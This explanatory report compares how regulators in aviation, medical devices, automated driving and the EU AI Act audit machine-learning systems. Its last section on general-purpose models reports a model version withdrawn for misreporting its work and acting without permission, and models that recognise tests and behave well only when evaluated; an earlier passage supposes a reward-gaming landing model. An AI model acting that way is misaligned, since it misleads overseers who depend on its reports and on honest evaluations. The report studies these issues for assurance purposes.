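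The developer could also monitor the pictures themselves. EASA's *CoDANN II*, the report on the second project with Daedalean, discusses "out-of-distribution" detection, which is meant to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It also covers ways to estimate uncertainty and to combine a network with conventional tracking software. An out-of-distribution detector might flag a snow-covered runway but miss a taxiway that the network mistakes for a runway, because that picture closely resembles the training data.

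The pilot is the simplest protection. In daylight and good visibility, she can see the runway and ignore bad guidance, but that is also when she least needs a landing aid. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) names perception in poor visibility as one of the problems that aviation is adopting machine learning to solve, because conventional engineering cannot readily solve it. In thick cloud, a pilot cannot check the network by looking out of the window, so the developer would need another protection of comparable quality.

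### The missing levels

Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA would at first not accept components trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, at assurance levels A or B. It would accept unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in examples without answers, only at level D.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
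|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No |
| B | Hazardous | No | No |
| C | Major | Yes | No |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes |

Extra rigour can take conventional software to level A, but according to the 2024 paper it cannot do this for a learned component, however good the records, explanations or proofs are. The landing aid might qualify at level C while it assists a pilot who can see the runway. It would need level A if it landed the aircraft in fog with no backup, because a mistake could then kill everyone on board.

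The ceiling lies roughly where testing stops being practical. The usual targets for large aircraft allow a major failure about once in 100,000 hours and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. With 100 copies on test, it would take about four months to demonstrate the first rate and 34 years to demonstrate the second. EASA may not have had this calculation in mind, but it suggests that good test results alone will not persuade a regulator to raise the ceiling. A developer would also need other evidence, such as the kind of proof that Collins Aerospace and EASA studied for networks with numerical inputs.

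EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA told Halldale that the proposal would still limit how critical an AI system may be, at least initially. The proposal would also forbid safety-related systems to keep learning in service, but developers could retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change. EASA's public summaries do not mention allowing learned components at levels A and B.

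Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, released in June 2026, could move the boundary slightly. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal introduces the idea of a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally been based on what happens when a system fails, with no credit for the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, if a developer demonstrates that a system makes flying safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be lowered by one. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, the level could not fall below a set floor, and a special EASA board would decide each case.

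If the ceiling for supervised learning stays at level C, a system that would normally need level B might then be eligible. That would be an important change, but the developer would still not have shown that the network is reliable enough for level B. EASA would be accepting weaker evidence about the network because of what it gains elsewhere.

The benefit also needs evidence. Suppose a landing aid prevented ten accidents per million flights and caused one. The trade would be excellent, but the developer would have to establish both figures before the system was in wide use. Some of the data could come from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to gather experience. These flights can show how often the network is wrong, but they are less informative about accidents prevented, because the developer has to estimate what the pilot would have done with the guidance.

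### What the newest concept paper adds

The rules proposed in 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA plans to extend them later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrid systems and generative AI. Proposed Issue 3 adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, or "advanced automation" (EASA, 2026), but it has no legal force.

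In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and a training program rewards those that lead to good results. The training data depends on the actions the model takes, so an assessor has to examine the simulator, the training scenarios and the reward rather than a fixed set of labelled pictures. An aircraft model that gets a point for every smooth landing might learn to put off difficult landings unless the reward also penalises delay.

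Symbolic AI draws conclusions from written rules or facts, as the theorem prover in Landgrebe's chatbot does. In the 2024 paper, EASA noted that aviation's safety standards were leading some applicants to return to such methods. This fits the German experts' preference for models that are transparent by design. But an assessor may not foresee every conclusion a program could draw from thousands of readable rules.

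Proposed Issue 3 also covers language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a cautious approach to allowing ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their use may be and careful evaluation of their performance. Learning assurance would be difficult for a buyer to apply to such a model. The landing aid's developer can list runway lengths and sun angles, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a pilot might type. The buyer may also know little about the training data. Restricting the model to one task, such as summarising maintenance notes that an engineer then checks, would at least give the assessor something definite to test. The paper excludes artificial general intelligence as beyond what anyone can currently certify.

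At Level 3, the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. A person can still intervene remotely at Level 3A when the system raises an alert, but no person is involved at Level 3B. For these cases, the paper proposes "remote oversight" by a person and "delegated oversight" by an independent system that imitates a watchful human. An oversight system built from conventional software would be easier to certify, but engineers would have to specify everything a good pilot might notice. If they used machine learning instead, they would have a second learned component to certify.

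None of this is close to routine use. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

### Rules and standards still in draft

In autumn 2026, the main documents were at these stages:

| Document | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | General EASA requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
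| Second EASA proposal | Application of these requirements to particular fields of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| Proposed Issue 3 | Guidance on further techniques and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for developing learned components | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA guidance | Approval in the United States | In development |

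The first EASA proposal, which EASA says responds to the EU AI Act, sets general specifications for trustworthy AI. The second is especially important for developers because it is supposed to link those specifications to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. Until it takes effect, developers depend on special conditions and early talks with the authority.

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, and its American counterpart SAE set up the committee behind ED-324/ARP6983 in 2019. The committee, which includes manufacturers, authorities and universities, first published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which invited comments on a draft in August 2025, gives the standard's title as "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval of Aeronautical Products Implementing AI". Judging by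 that title, the standard almost certainly governs how a product is developed, although a process standard can also require tests of the finished product, as DO-178C does.

The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting that same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. That June, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard among almost 150 under development. In October, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still showed it as a draft, with a new date of 31 December. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027. A developer who starts a project now therefore has to guess at some of the final requirements.

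The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which stops changing once training is over, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with low-risk uses. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in July 2026 that the FAA and EASA were still developing guidance on model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. In June 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported that leaders of the two agencies would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation. Manufacturers have an interest in this coordination because a product approved on only one side of the Atlantic loses much of its market.

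### The first applicant

The learned component that seemed closest to approval was PilotEye, also from Daedalean. It uses cameras and a neural network to spot other aircraft, drones and birds, and warns the pilot. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes it as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems, which do not detect everything. Many gliders and drones, for instance, carry no transponder, the device that reports an aircraft's position. PilotEye is a sensible first candidate under EASA's ceiling because it advises a pilot who can still look outside, and its makers want it approved at level C.

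Its expected approval date has moved repeatedly. The avionics manufacturer Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021, with EASA reviewing the system at the same time (Future Transport News, *Behind the Scenes*). Daedalean hoped for approval by early 2025 (Warwick, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*). In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that approval was expected at the end of that year and that the regulators had completed two of their four audits. The head of EASA's AI programme later said that an AI traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026 and that continuous safety assessment would support it in service (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*).

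There has been no public sign of that approval since. When EASA summarised its recent AI work in September 2026, it listed concept papers, a rule proposal and research, but no certified product. The delay does not show that the network failed an audit, because aircraft certification is often late for other reasons, and PilotEye also contains cameras, computers and conventional software that the authorities have to approve.

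Runway-overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, might also have been the first AI system EASA certified. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected it to come before traffic detection. In July 2026, EASA certified a runway-overrun alerting system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners. But CAPA's *Embraer receives EASA certification for ROAAS technology on E-Jet E2 aircraft* does not mention machine learning, and an engineer can calculate stopping distance from speed, weight and braking without it.

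## What do medical devices and automated cars show about auditing the maker?

Aviation authorities are still writing their rules for machine-learning software, but radiologists already use it to read scans, and robotaxis carry passengers without a driver. Regulators in medicine and road transport have therefore had to decide what evidence to accept. Medicine also has a notorious case, which predates this software, in which auditors examined the maker for years and missed what was wrong with the product.

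### The wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants with the CE mark that medical devices need in the European Union. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess manufacturers. Manufacturers may choose their notified body, and PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Under the procedure that applied, TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and audited PIP's quality system, which covered how the company designed, made and inspected its implants. TÜV Rheinland stresses in a 2023 statement, *PIP breast implants*, that it certified this system and never tested the implants.

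PIP filled implants with an industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. A French appeal court dated the start of the fraud to late 2002, according to a ruling by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court. TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and PIP's founder later received a four-year prison sentence.

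Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown the auditors that PIP was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law required of an assessor.

In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body must be alert but has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look through business records. If evidence suggests that a device may not comply, the notified body must take all the steps needed to meet its obligations, which include suspending or withdrawing a certificate when necessary. The court also held that the notified body's involvement is meant to protect patients, but it left national law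 to settle when patients can claim damages.

An assessor must look harder once there is evidence of a problem, but that evidence may be in records she has no general duty to read. German and French courts dealt with this gap differently. A German appeal court accepted that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), later ruled that patients could in principle sue a notified body, because the rules exist partly to protect them. Even so, TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, and the last German claim failed in 2023.

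In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held TÜV Rheinland liable and awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety. It reasoned that an assessor should have compared how much gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier with how many implants it made. Suppose an implant takes 300 grams of gel and a company makes 50,000 implants a year. The company needs 15 tonnes of gel, so if it bought only five tonnes, most of the implants must contain something else.

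PIP's recorded purchases of approved gel were too small for its output, and in 2004 they were zero. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation agreed that this mismatch justified an unannounced visit. Auditors had also found significant, recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down and recommended keeping the certificate. The court also criticised the French subcontractor that took part in the audits for growing too close to PIP.

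The ruling was only a partial victory for the patients. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the judges overturned all or part of several appeal judgments and sent the disputes to a court in Lyon. The company maintains that PIP deceived it with complete sets of false documents, and French criminal courts treated the company as a victim of the fraud. But in January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

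The courts also worked from different facts. According to the German court, TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. The French judges found that its auditors had access to the accounts and had checked order forms for raw materials, so by their account the auditors had the crucial figures but did not add them up.

PIP shows the risk of relying on process audits, but better process evidence would also have exposed the fraud. A chemist could have tested one implant from a hospital shelf, or an accountant could have compared two totals. Acme's assessor could make similar checks. If Acme's records list 200,000 labelled pictures but its invoices from the labelling company cover only 40,000, somebody has to explain the other 160,000. She could also check that the network on an X11 in a customer's mine matches the one the laboratory tested, which a program can do in a few seconds. The EU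 regulation that replaced the old directive requires notified bodies to visit unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices.

But PIP's managers knew what was in the implants. A company that trains a neural network may report honestly and still not know that the network relies on orange vests. Unannounced visits can catch a manufacturer who conceals a fault, but they do little to uncover one that nobody at the company has noticed.

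### Trusting the company first

In July 2017, while the PIP cases were going through the courts, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a pilot programme called Pre-Cert. The FDA believed that its rules, written for hardware, did not suit software that developers update every few weeks. pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022) describes the aim of Pre-Cert as certifying companies and their internal processes instead of individual devices and apps.

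Under Pre-Cert, a company would first undergo an "excellence appraisal" of its culture and practices, based on measures it could track over time. If it did well, its products would get a shorter review before sale, and the company would monitor their performance afterwards. Pre-Cert therefore still called for some evidence about the products themselves, but much of it would be collected after release.

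FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the plan failed. Only nine companies took part, because a US paperwork law requires agencies to get special approval before collecting the same information from ten or more. FDA could not require the nine to provide more than the law already demanded. They volunteered a lot of extra information, but each measured its work differently, and FDA struggled to turn the results into a repeatable method.

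FDA also had to run the live tests through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of device, and few of the participants' products qualified. When FDA classifies a device this way, it sets conditions that also apply to later devices of the same kind from any maker. A rule designed for a company with an excellent appraisal would therefore have covered competitors that nobody had appraised.

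FDA staff also took old applications and replaced some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that the company was precertified, provided they did not have to look into it further, or a full report they could examine in depth. Summaries in between raised more questions than they answered. Brajovic and colleagues' four cards for developers could cause the same problem if an assessor receives them without the underlying records.

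In September 2022 FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing powers. According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, an expert who had warned about this early on felt vindicated. FDA still liked the idea and asked Congress for new authority. The pilot failed for legal and practical reasons, so its failure does not show that auditing companies is a bad way to regulate software. With nine volunteers and so few devices, the pilot could hardly have confirmed the assumption the scheme depended on, that well-run companies make safer software.

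### How an AI device reaches the clinic

The FDA has continued to assess devices one at a time. By July 2025 its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. Most came through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. The manufacturer must also run a quality system that the FDA can inspect, but a good quality system is not enough to get a device cleared.

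The main evidence of how well scan-reading software performs is usually a test on stored images with known diagnoses. Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs and finds 95 of 100 in a test set. With 95 per cent confidence, its true detection rate is between 89 and 98 per cent. That may be good enough for a program that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, because the radiologist will eventually read the others too. A hundred cases can be enough to check this kind of performance, so testing is far more useful here than for aircraft software.

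The tests are often weaker than they could be. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., Nature Medicine, 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. Manufacturers had relied only on retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began, for 126 of them. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before following new patients. The summaries for 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site. Some manufacturers may have done more testing than the summaries show, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device would not know about it.

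A manufacturer that retrained its model used to face a possible need for new clearance. In December 2022, three months after the Pre-Cert report, Congress gave FDA the power to authorise planned changes in advance, a narrower power than FDA had asked for. A manufacturer can now submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. The plan describes the intended changes and the protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

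For the collapsed-lung program, the plan might allow retraining on pictures from new X-ray machines. The protocol would specify where the new pictures come from, how the company keeps them separate from the test set, and which scores the new version has to reach. If the program had to find at least 93 of 100 collapsed lungs, the company could not release a retrained version that found 91. FDA is trusting the company to run the test honestly, much as it would have under Pre-Cert, but only for one product and a limited set of changes, and it has seen the pass mark in advance.

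The FDA defines transparency broadly. In principles published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, it says users should learn what a device is for, how it was developed, how well it performs, what its limits are and, when available, its "logic". A manufacturer can therefore get a device cleared without explaining individual outputs.

American law gives explanations much more weight in the rules on which software counts as a medical device. Some software that advises doctors is exempt, so its maker needs no clearance. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, but if a program suggests treatments from a patient's written record, an explanation can help its maker avoid FDA review. An unfaithful explanation would be especially harmful in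 such a program, because no regulator has checked it.

### Does the doctor need a heat map?

In a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called explainability a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows which part of an X-ray affected the model's output but not what the model responded to there, and people tend to assume it was what they would have looked for themselves. The article recommends thorough testing, both on the developer's own data and on patients from elsewhere, and advises against requiring explainability for clinical use. Medicine already accepts drugs based on trials, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

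A test of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, supports this view. Hundreds of American hospitals used the system, made by the software company Epic. Wong and colleagues did not need to know how the model worked to test it. They compared its warnings with what happened to patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, and reported in 2021 that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases.

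The best reply is that the COVID-19 X-ray models used shortcuts that might also have worked at the next hospital, so testing there might not have exposed them. This also makes the comparison with drug trials less reassuring. A drug does the same thing to a patient in any hospital, but a model that relies on the marker in the corner of an X-ray may stop working when the hospital buys a new machine.

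The two sides mostly have different readers of heat maps in mind, though. Researchers auditing a model can check their reading of a heat map by editing the images, while a doctor has only one map and a few minutes to look at it. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with troubleshooting and auditing a model, but they object to giving a doctor a heat map and expecting her to recognise when the model is wrong.

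Jabbour and colleagues tested that expectation in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Each clinician received advice from a reasonably accurate model on some cases and from a deliberately biased model on others, such as one skewed toward diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The researchers chose at random which clinicians also saw heat maps.

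| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0 per cent without AI |
|---|---|
| Advice from the standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| The same advice with a heat map | +4.4 |
| Advice from a biased model | −11.3 |
| The same advice with a heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by only about two points, possibly by chance. This was an online survey, so the clinicians had no real patients and no colleagues to ask, and better explanations might help more. But the result is poor support for a law that exempts software from review because doctors can check the reasons for its output.

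### Three standards for one camera

Carmakers use three international standards that address different reasons why a system can be dangerous. Consider a car that brakes by itself when a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera picture:

| Standard | What it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software that malfunctions | A short circuit stops the braking command |
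| ISO 21448 | A system that works as designed but is not good enough, or that people foreseeably misuse | Low sun blinds the camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in the AI component that could make the vehicle unsafe | The network misses people in wheelchairs because the training pictures contain very few |

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, works well for faults such as a short circuit, but less well when the sun blinds a camera that is working as specified, because nothing has broken.

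ISO 21448 was written for such cases. It sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system is dangerous in them. Engineers can address a known dangerous situation directly, for example by adding a radar or switching the function off when the sun is low. The developer has to search for unknown dangerous situations through simulation and test driving until it can argue that few remain. The statistical limits on testing apply to that argument too, since the rarest dangers take the most testing to find.

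The same standard also recommends analysing what a learned model bases its decisions on, as Fresz and colleagues point out. A carmaker could turn this advice into a criterion, such as requiring at least 90 per cent of the heat map's score to fall on the pedestrian in 95 per cent of test pictures. The carmaker could calculate this for every new version of the network, and a sudden drop would be a good reason to investigate. But the network might pass because the map is unfaithful, or fail because it uses the kerb to judge whether the pedestrian is about to step into the road. The standard recommends the analysis as one way to increase trust in the software, so the analysis supplements tests of whether the car brakes.

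ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of the other two standards to AI components. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it. The document covers how developers specify, collect and check datasets, how they train and test the model, and how they monitor it once the cars are on the road. Developers use this evidence to argue that the component is safe enough for its role in the vehicle. Much of ISO/PAS 8800 resembles EASA's learning assurance, but it has no equivalent of EASA's ceiling at level C.

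### An audited company and a safety case

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. There are two regulations because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of another treaty, including the United States and Canada, and each member must put it into national law. Canada still has to do this, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

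UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules should enter into force about a month after adoption. That would be unusually quick for Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

The manufacturer first needs an audited safety management system, which is the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk from design until the last vehicle is retired. It then writes a safety case arguing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as the sources of test results for this argument. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report how they perform, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

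The rules deliberately focus on the maker and its argument. According to a report of the forum's March 2026 session on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A fixed test makes sense for a brake, which has to stop a car within a certain distance. But if regulators published 50 traffic situations for automated cars, manufacturers could tune their systems to those 50 and learn little about how the cars would handle other situations.

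But a safety case without fixed pass marks depends heavily on the people who judge it. A manufacturer might claim that its robotaxi turns left across oncoming traffic as safely as a careful driver, and submit results from a million simulated turns, 500 track turns and 20,000 turns on real roads. The simulated turns are weak evidence unless the simulated cars brake and the simulated drivers react like real ones, so the rules also require manufacturers to show that their test tools are credible. An assessor could ask the company to simulate the 500 track turns and compare the results. She would still have to decide how closely they must match, and an assessor in another country may decide differently.

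"Competent and careful" is also hard to turn into a number. Crash statistics cover all drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so a system could be safer than the average driver and still be less safe than a careful one.

Bennett Jones adds that the systems are not allowed to rely on AI that modifies itself while in use. A manufacturer can therefore test the same model it puts on the road, at least until the next update. Neither Bennett Jones nor UN News mentions a duty to explain how a network recognises a pedestrian. As in EASA's framework, the recorder may be more useful after an accident than an explanation prepared before approval, because investigators can use it to see what the system detected and what it did next.

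### What 56.7 million miles can show

American robotaxis went into service before these rules existed. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no federal authority has to approve an automated driving system before sale, though some states, such as California, require a permit. This gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, time to collect product evidence on public roads.

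Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published the results in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They counted crashes over 56.7 million miles driven without a human in the driver's seat, up to January 2025, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For comparison, they estimated how often human drivers crash on the same kinds of road in those areas.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
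|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or worse, all crashes | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, collisions with another vehicle at a junction | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, collisions with another vehicle at a junction | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Serious injuries are rare, so the interval in the first row is wide. Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 61 per cent of the human rate, but even 61 per cent would be a large improvement. The miles driven provide almost no evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 fatal outcomes over the same distance, and Kalra and Paddock's calculation required 275 million miles without one.

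Waymo had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can check much of it because companies have to report many crashes to the federal government. The crash rates for human drivers are less certain, since people don't report every minor crash to the police and the researchers had to correct for the missing ones. Waymo also changed its software during those years, so its rates are an average over several versions. They apply to the cities and roads where the cars drove, so a company starting in a snowy city could not assume the same rates.

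Even with these reservations, this is the strongest evidence of safety for any learned system in this field, but it arrived after the cars were on the road. The decision to allow the first million miles had to rest on weaker evidence. The UN rules formalise this order by requiring an audit and a safety case before approval and crash data afterwards. Auditing the maker matters most at the start, when the regulator has to trust the company to notice problems early and report them. The PIP case shows why a regulator shouldn't depend on the company's reports alone. For cars, the regulator can compare those reports with police and insurance records, which the manufacturer doesn't write.

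American medical regulation instead starts with the product, and each device is tested before sale. This is feasible because testing on a few hundred scans can show whether a program is accurate enough to assist a radiologist, while no practical amount of driving before release could show how rarely a robotaxi kills someone. The claim that certifiers will rely mainly on process therefore fits the UN's rules for cars much better than the FDA's clearances. Regulators in both fields approve products without requiring explanations of individual decisions. Explanations have their largest legal role in the American exemption for advisory software, where they help a product avoid review.

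## What do general AI laws audit, and do they reach general-purpose models?

The FDA regulates medical devices and the UN's new rules cover automated vehicles, but the EU's AI Act applies across many fields. It sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act, including face recognition, hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks that nobody specified in advance.

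### How a high-risk system reaches the market

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. As the "provider", it needs a quality management system, and it also has to meet requirements for the software itself:

| Part of the Act | What the provider has to show | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17, quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data, risks and incidents, and who is responsible | Process |
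| Article 11, technical documentation | The design and the reasons for it, the data, and signed test reports | Both |
| Article 15, performance | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity suited to the purpose | Product |
| Article 13, transparency | Instructions that state the purpose, the tested accuracy and the known limits | Mainly product |

Except for biometrics, no use on the list requires an outside check before the software goes on sale. Providers assess their own systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online text of that part of the Act. Under the procedure in INNOQ's *Annex VI*, the provider then declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system meets the requirements. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this is a declaration rather than a certification.

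A provider of face recognition may also assess itself, but only if it has applied the European standards that support the Act. Otherwise a notified body must audit its quality system and examine its technical documentation. The provider can choose any notified body, as PIP could, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. A public authority assesses those systems.

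Under Annex VII, which governs this route, the notified body can demand more tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. But it can ask for the trained model only when necessary and after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. An assessor who wants to make her own heat maps instead of relying on the provider's may therefore have trouble getting the model.

### Interpreting an output without explaining it

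Article 13 requires enough transparency for the deployer, in this case the employer, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not require feature attributions or any other XAI method. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". For the hiring software, the provider might write that about seven in ten applicants with a score above 80 passed the interview, and that scores are unreliable for people who have changed careers. With that information, an employer can use the score sensibly without knowing why a particular applicant got 83.

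Other articles come closer to requiring explanations. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain decisions that significantly affect them. A rejected job applicant could ask what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The employer might answer with a feature attribution, but the Act contains no test of whether the attribution is faithful.

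### The first standard covers procedures

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Providers also need harmonised standards, because authorities presume that a provider following one meets the legal requirements it covers. The first deals with quality management. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft, prEN 18286, came out on 30 October 2025 and turned Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished standard in July 2026 as part of a broader suite still in development.

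The standard should support the presumption for Article 17 and for one sentence of Article 11 once the EU's Official Journal cites it; publication alone is not enough. Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software, noted after publication that the Journal had not yet cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date the standard took effect, but taking effect is a separate step from citation.

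Even with the citation, a face recognition company could not assess itself, because self-assessment depends on standards for the system's own requirements, such as accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies have finished the standard for a provider's procedures before those for the system itself, so a provider can put its procedures in order but does not yet have a harmonised way to measure how well its system works.

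### Could an authority certify a general-purpose model?

If the hiring company builds its product on a language model, the Act's requirements apply to the product. The company can test how well the product ranks applicants, because ranking is a single task with a limited range of inputs. The underlying model needs no conformity assessment of its own. Certifying that model the way aviation authorities certify a component would require several things that nobody can currently provide.

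The first is a bounded domain. The developer of the landing aid could divide its operating conditions into 15,625 combinations and make a case for which ones mattered. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs that are 20 fragments long. Most of these are nonsense, but the rest include legal questions, love letters and instructions to repair a database. A developer can restrict what users may ask, but it would then be seeking approval for a narrower product.

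Requirements are just as hard to list. An auditor can trace "a single push on the red button must stop all movement" to code and tests. But OpenAI wants its models to stay within the scope a user has authorised, and the meaning of that requirement changes with every task. A user who asks a model to "fix the failing test" may or may not want it to install new software, and engineers can write thousands of such examples without completing the list.

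Behaviour also changes between versions. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post that quotes the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had or had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. A certificate for GPT-6 Astra would not have shown how the new version behaved. Likewise, the hiring company could not rely on its old test results if its supplier switched models.

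Finally, an assessor needs tests that the model does not recognise as tests. Suppose she runs 3,000 independent test conversations and sees no harmful act. Under the 3/λ rule, she could claim with 95 per cent confidence that such acts occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 tell her anything about its ordinary behaviour. With r for the share it recognises and n for the number of tests, the limit becomes

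3 / ((1 − r) × n) = 3 / 300 = 1 in 100

She also has to know r. Counting the conversations in which the model says it seems to be in a test gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic described a real case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report on tests and safeguards published with the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version remarked on being tested so often that more of the same tests would reveal little about its intentions.

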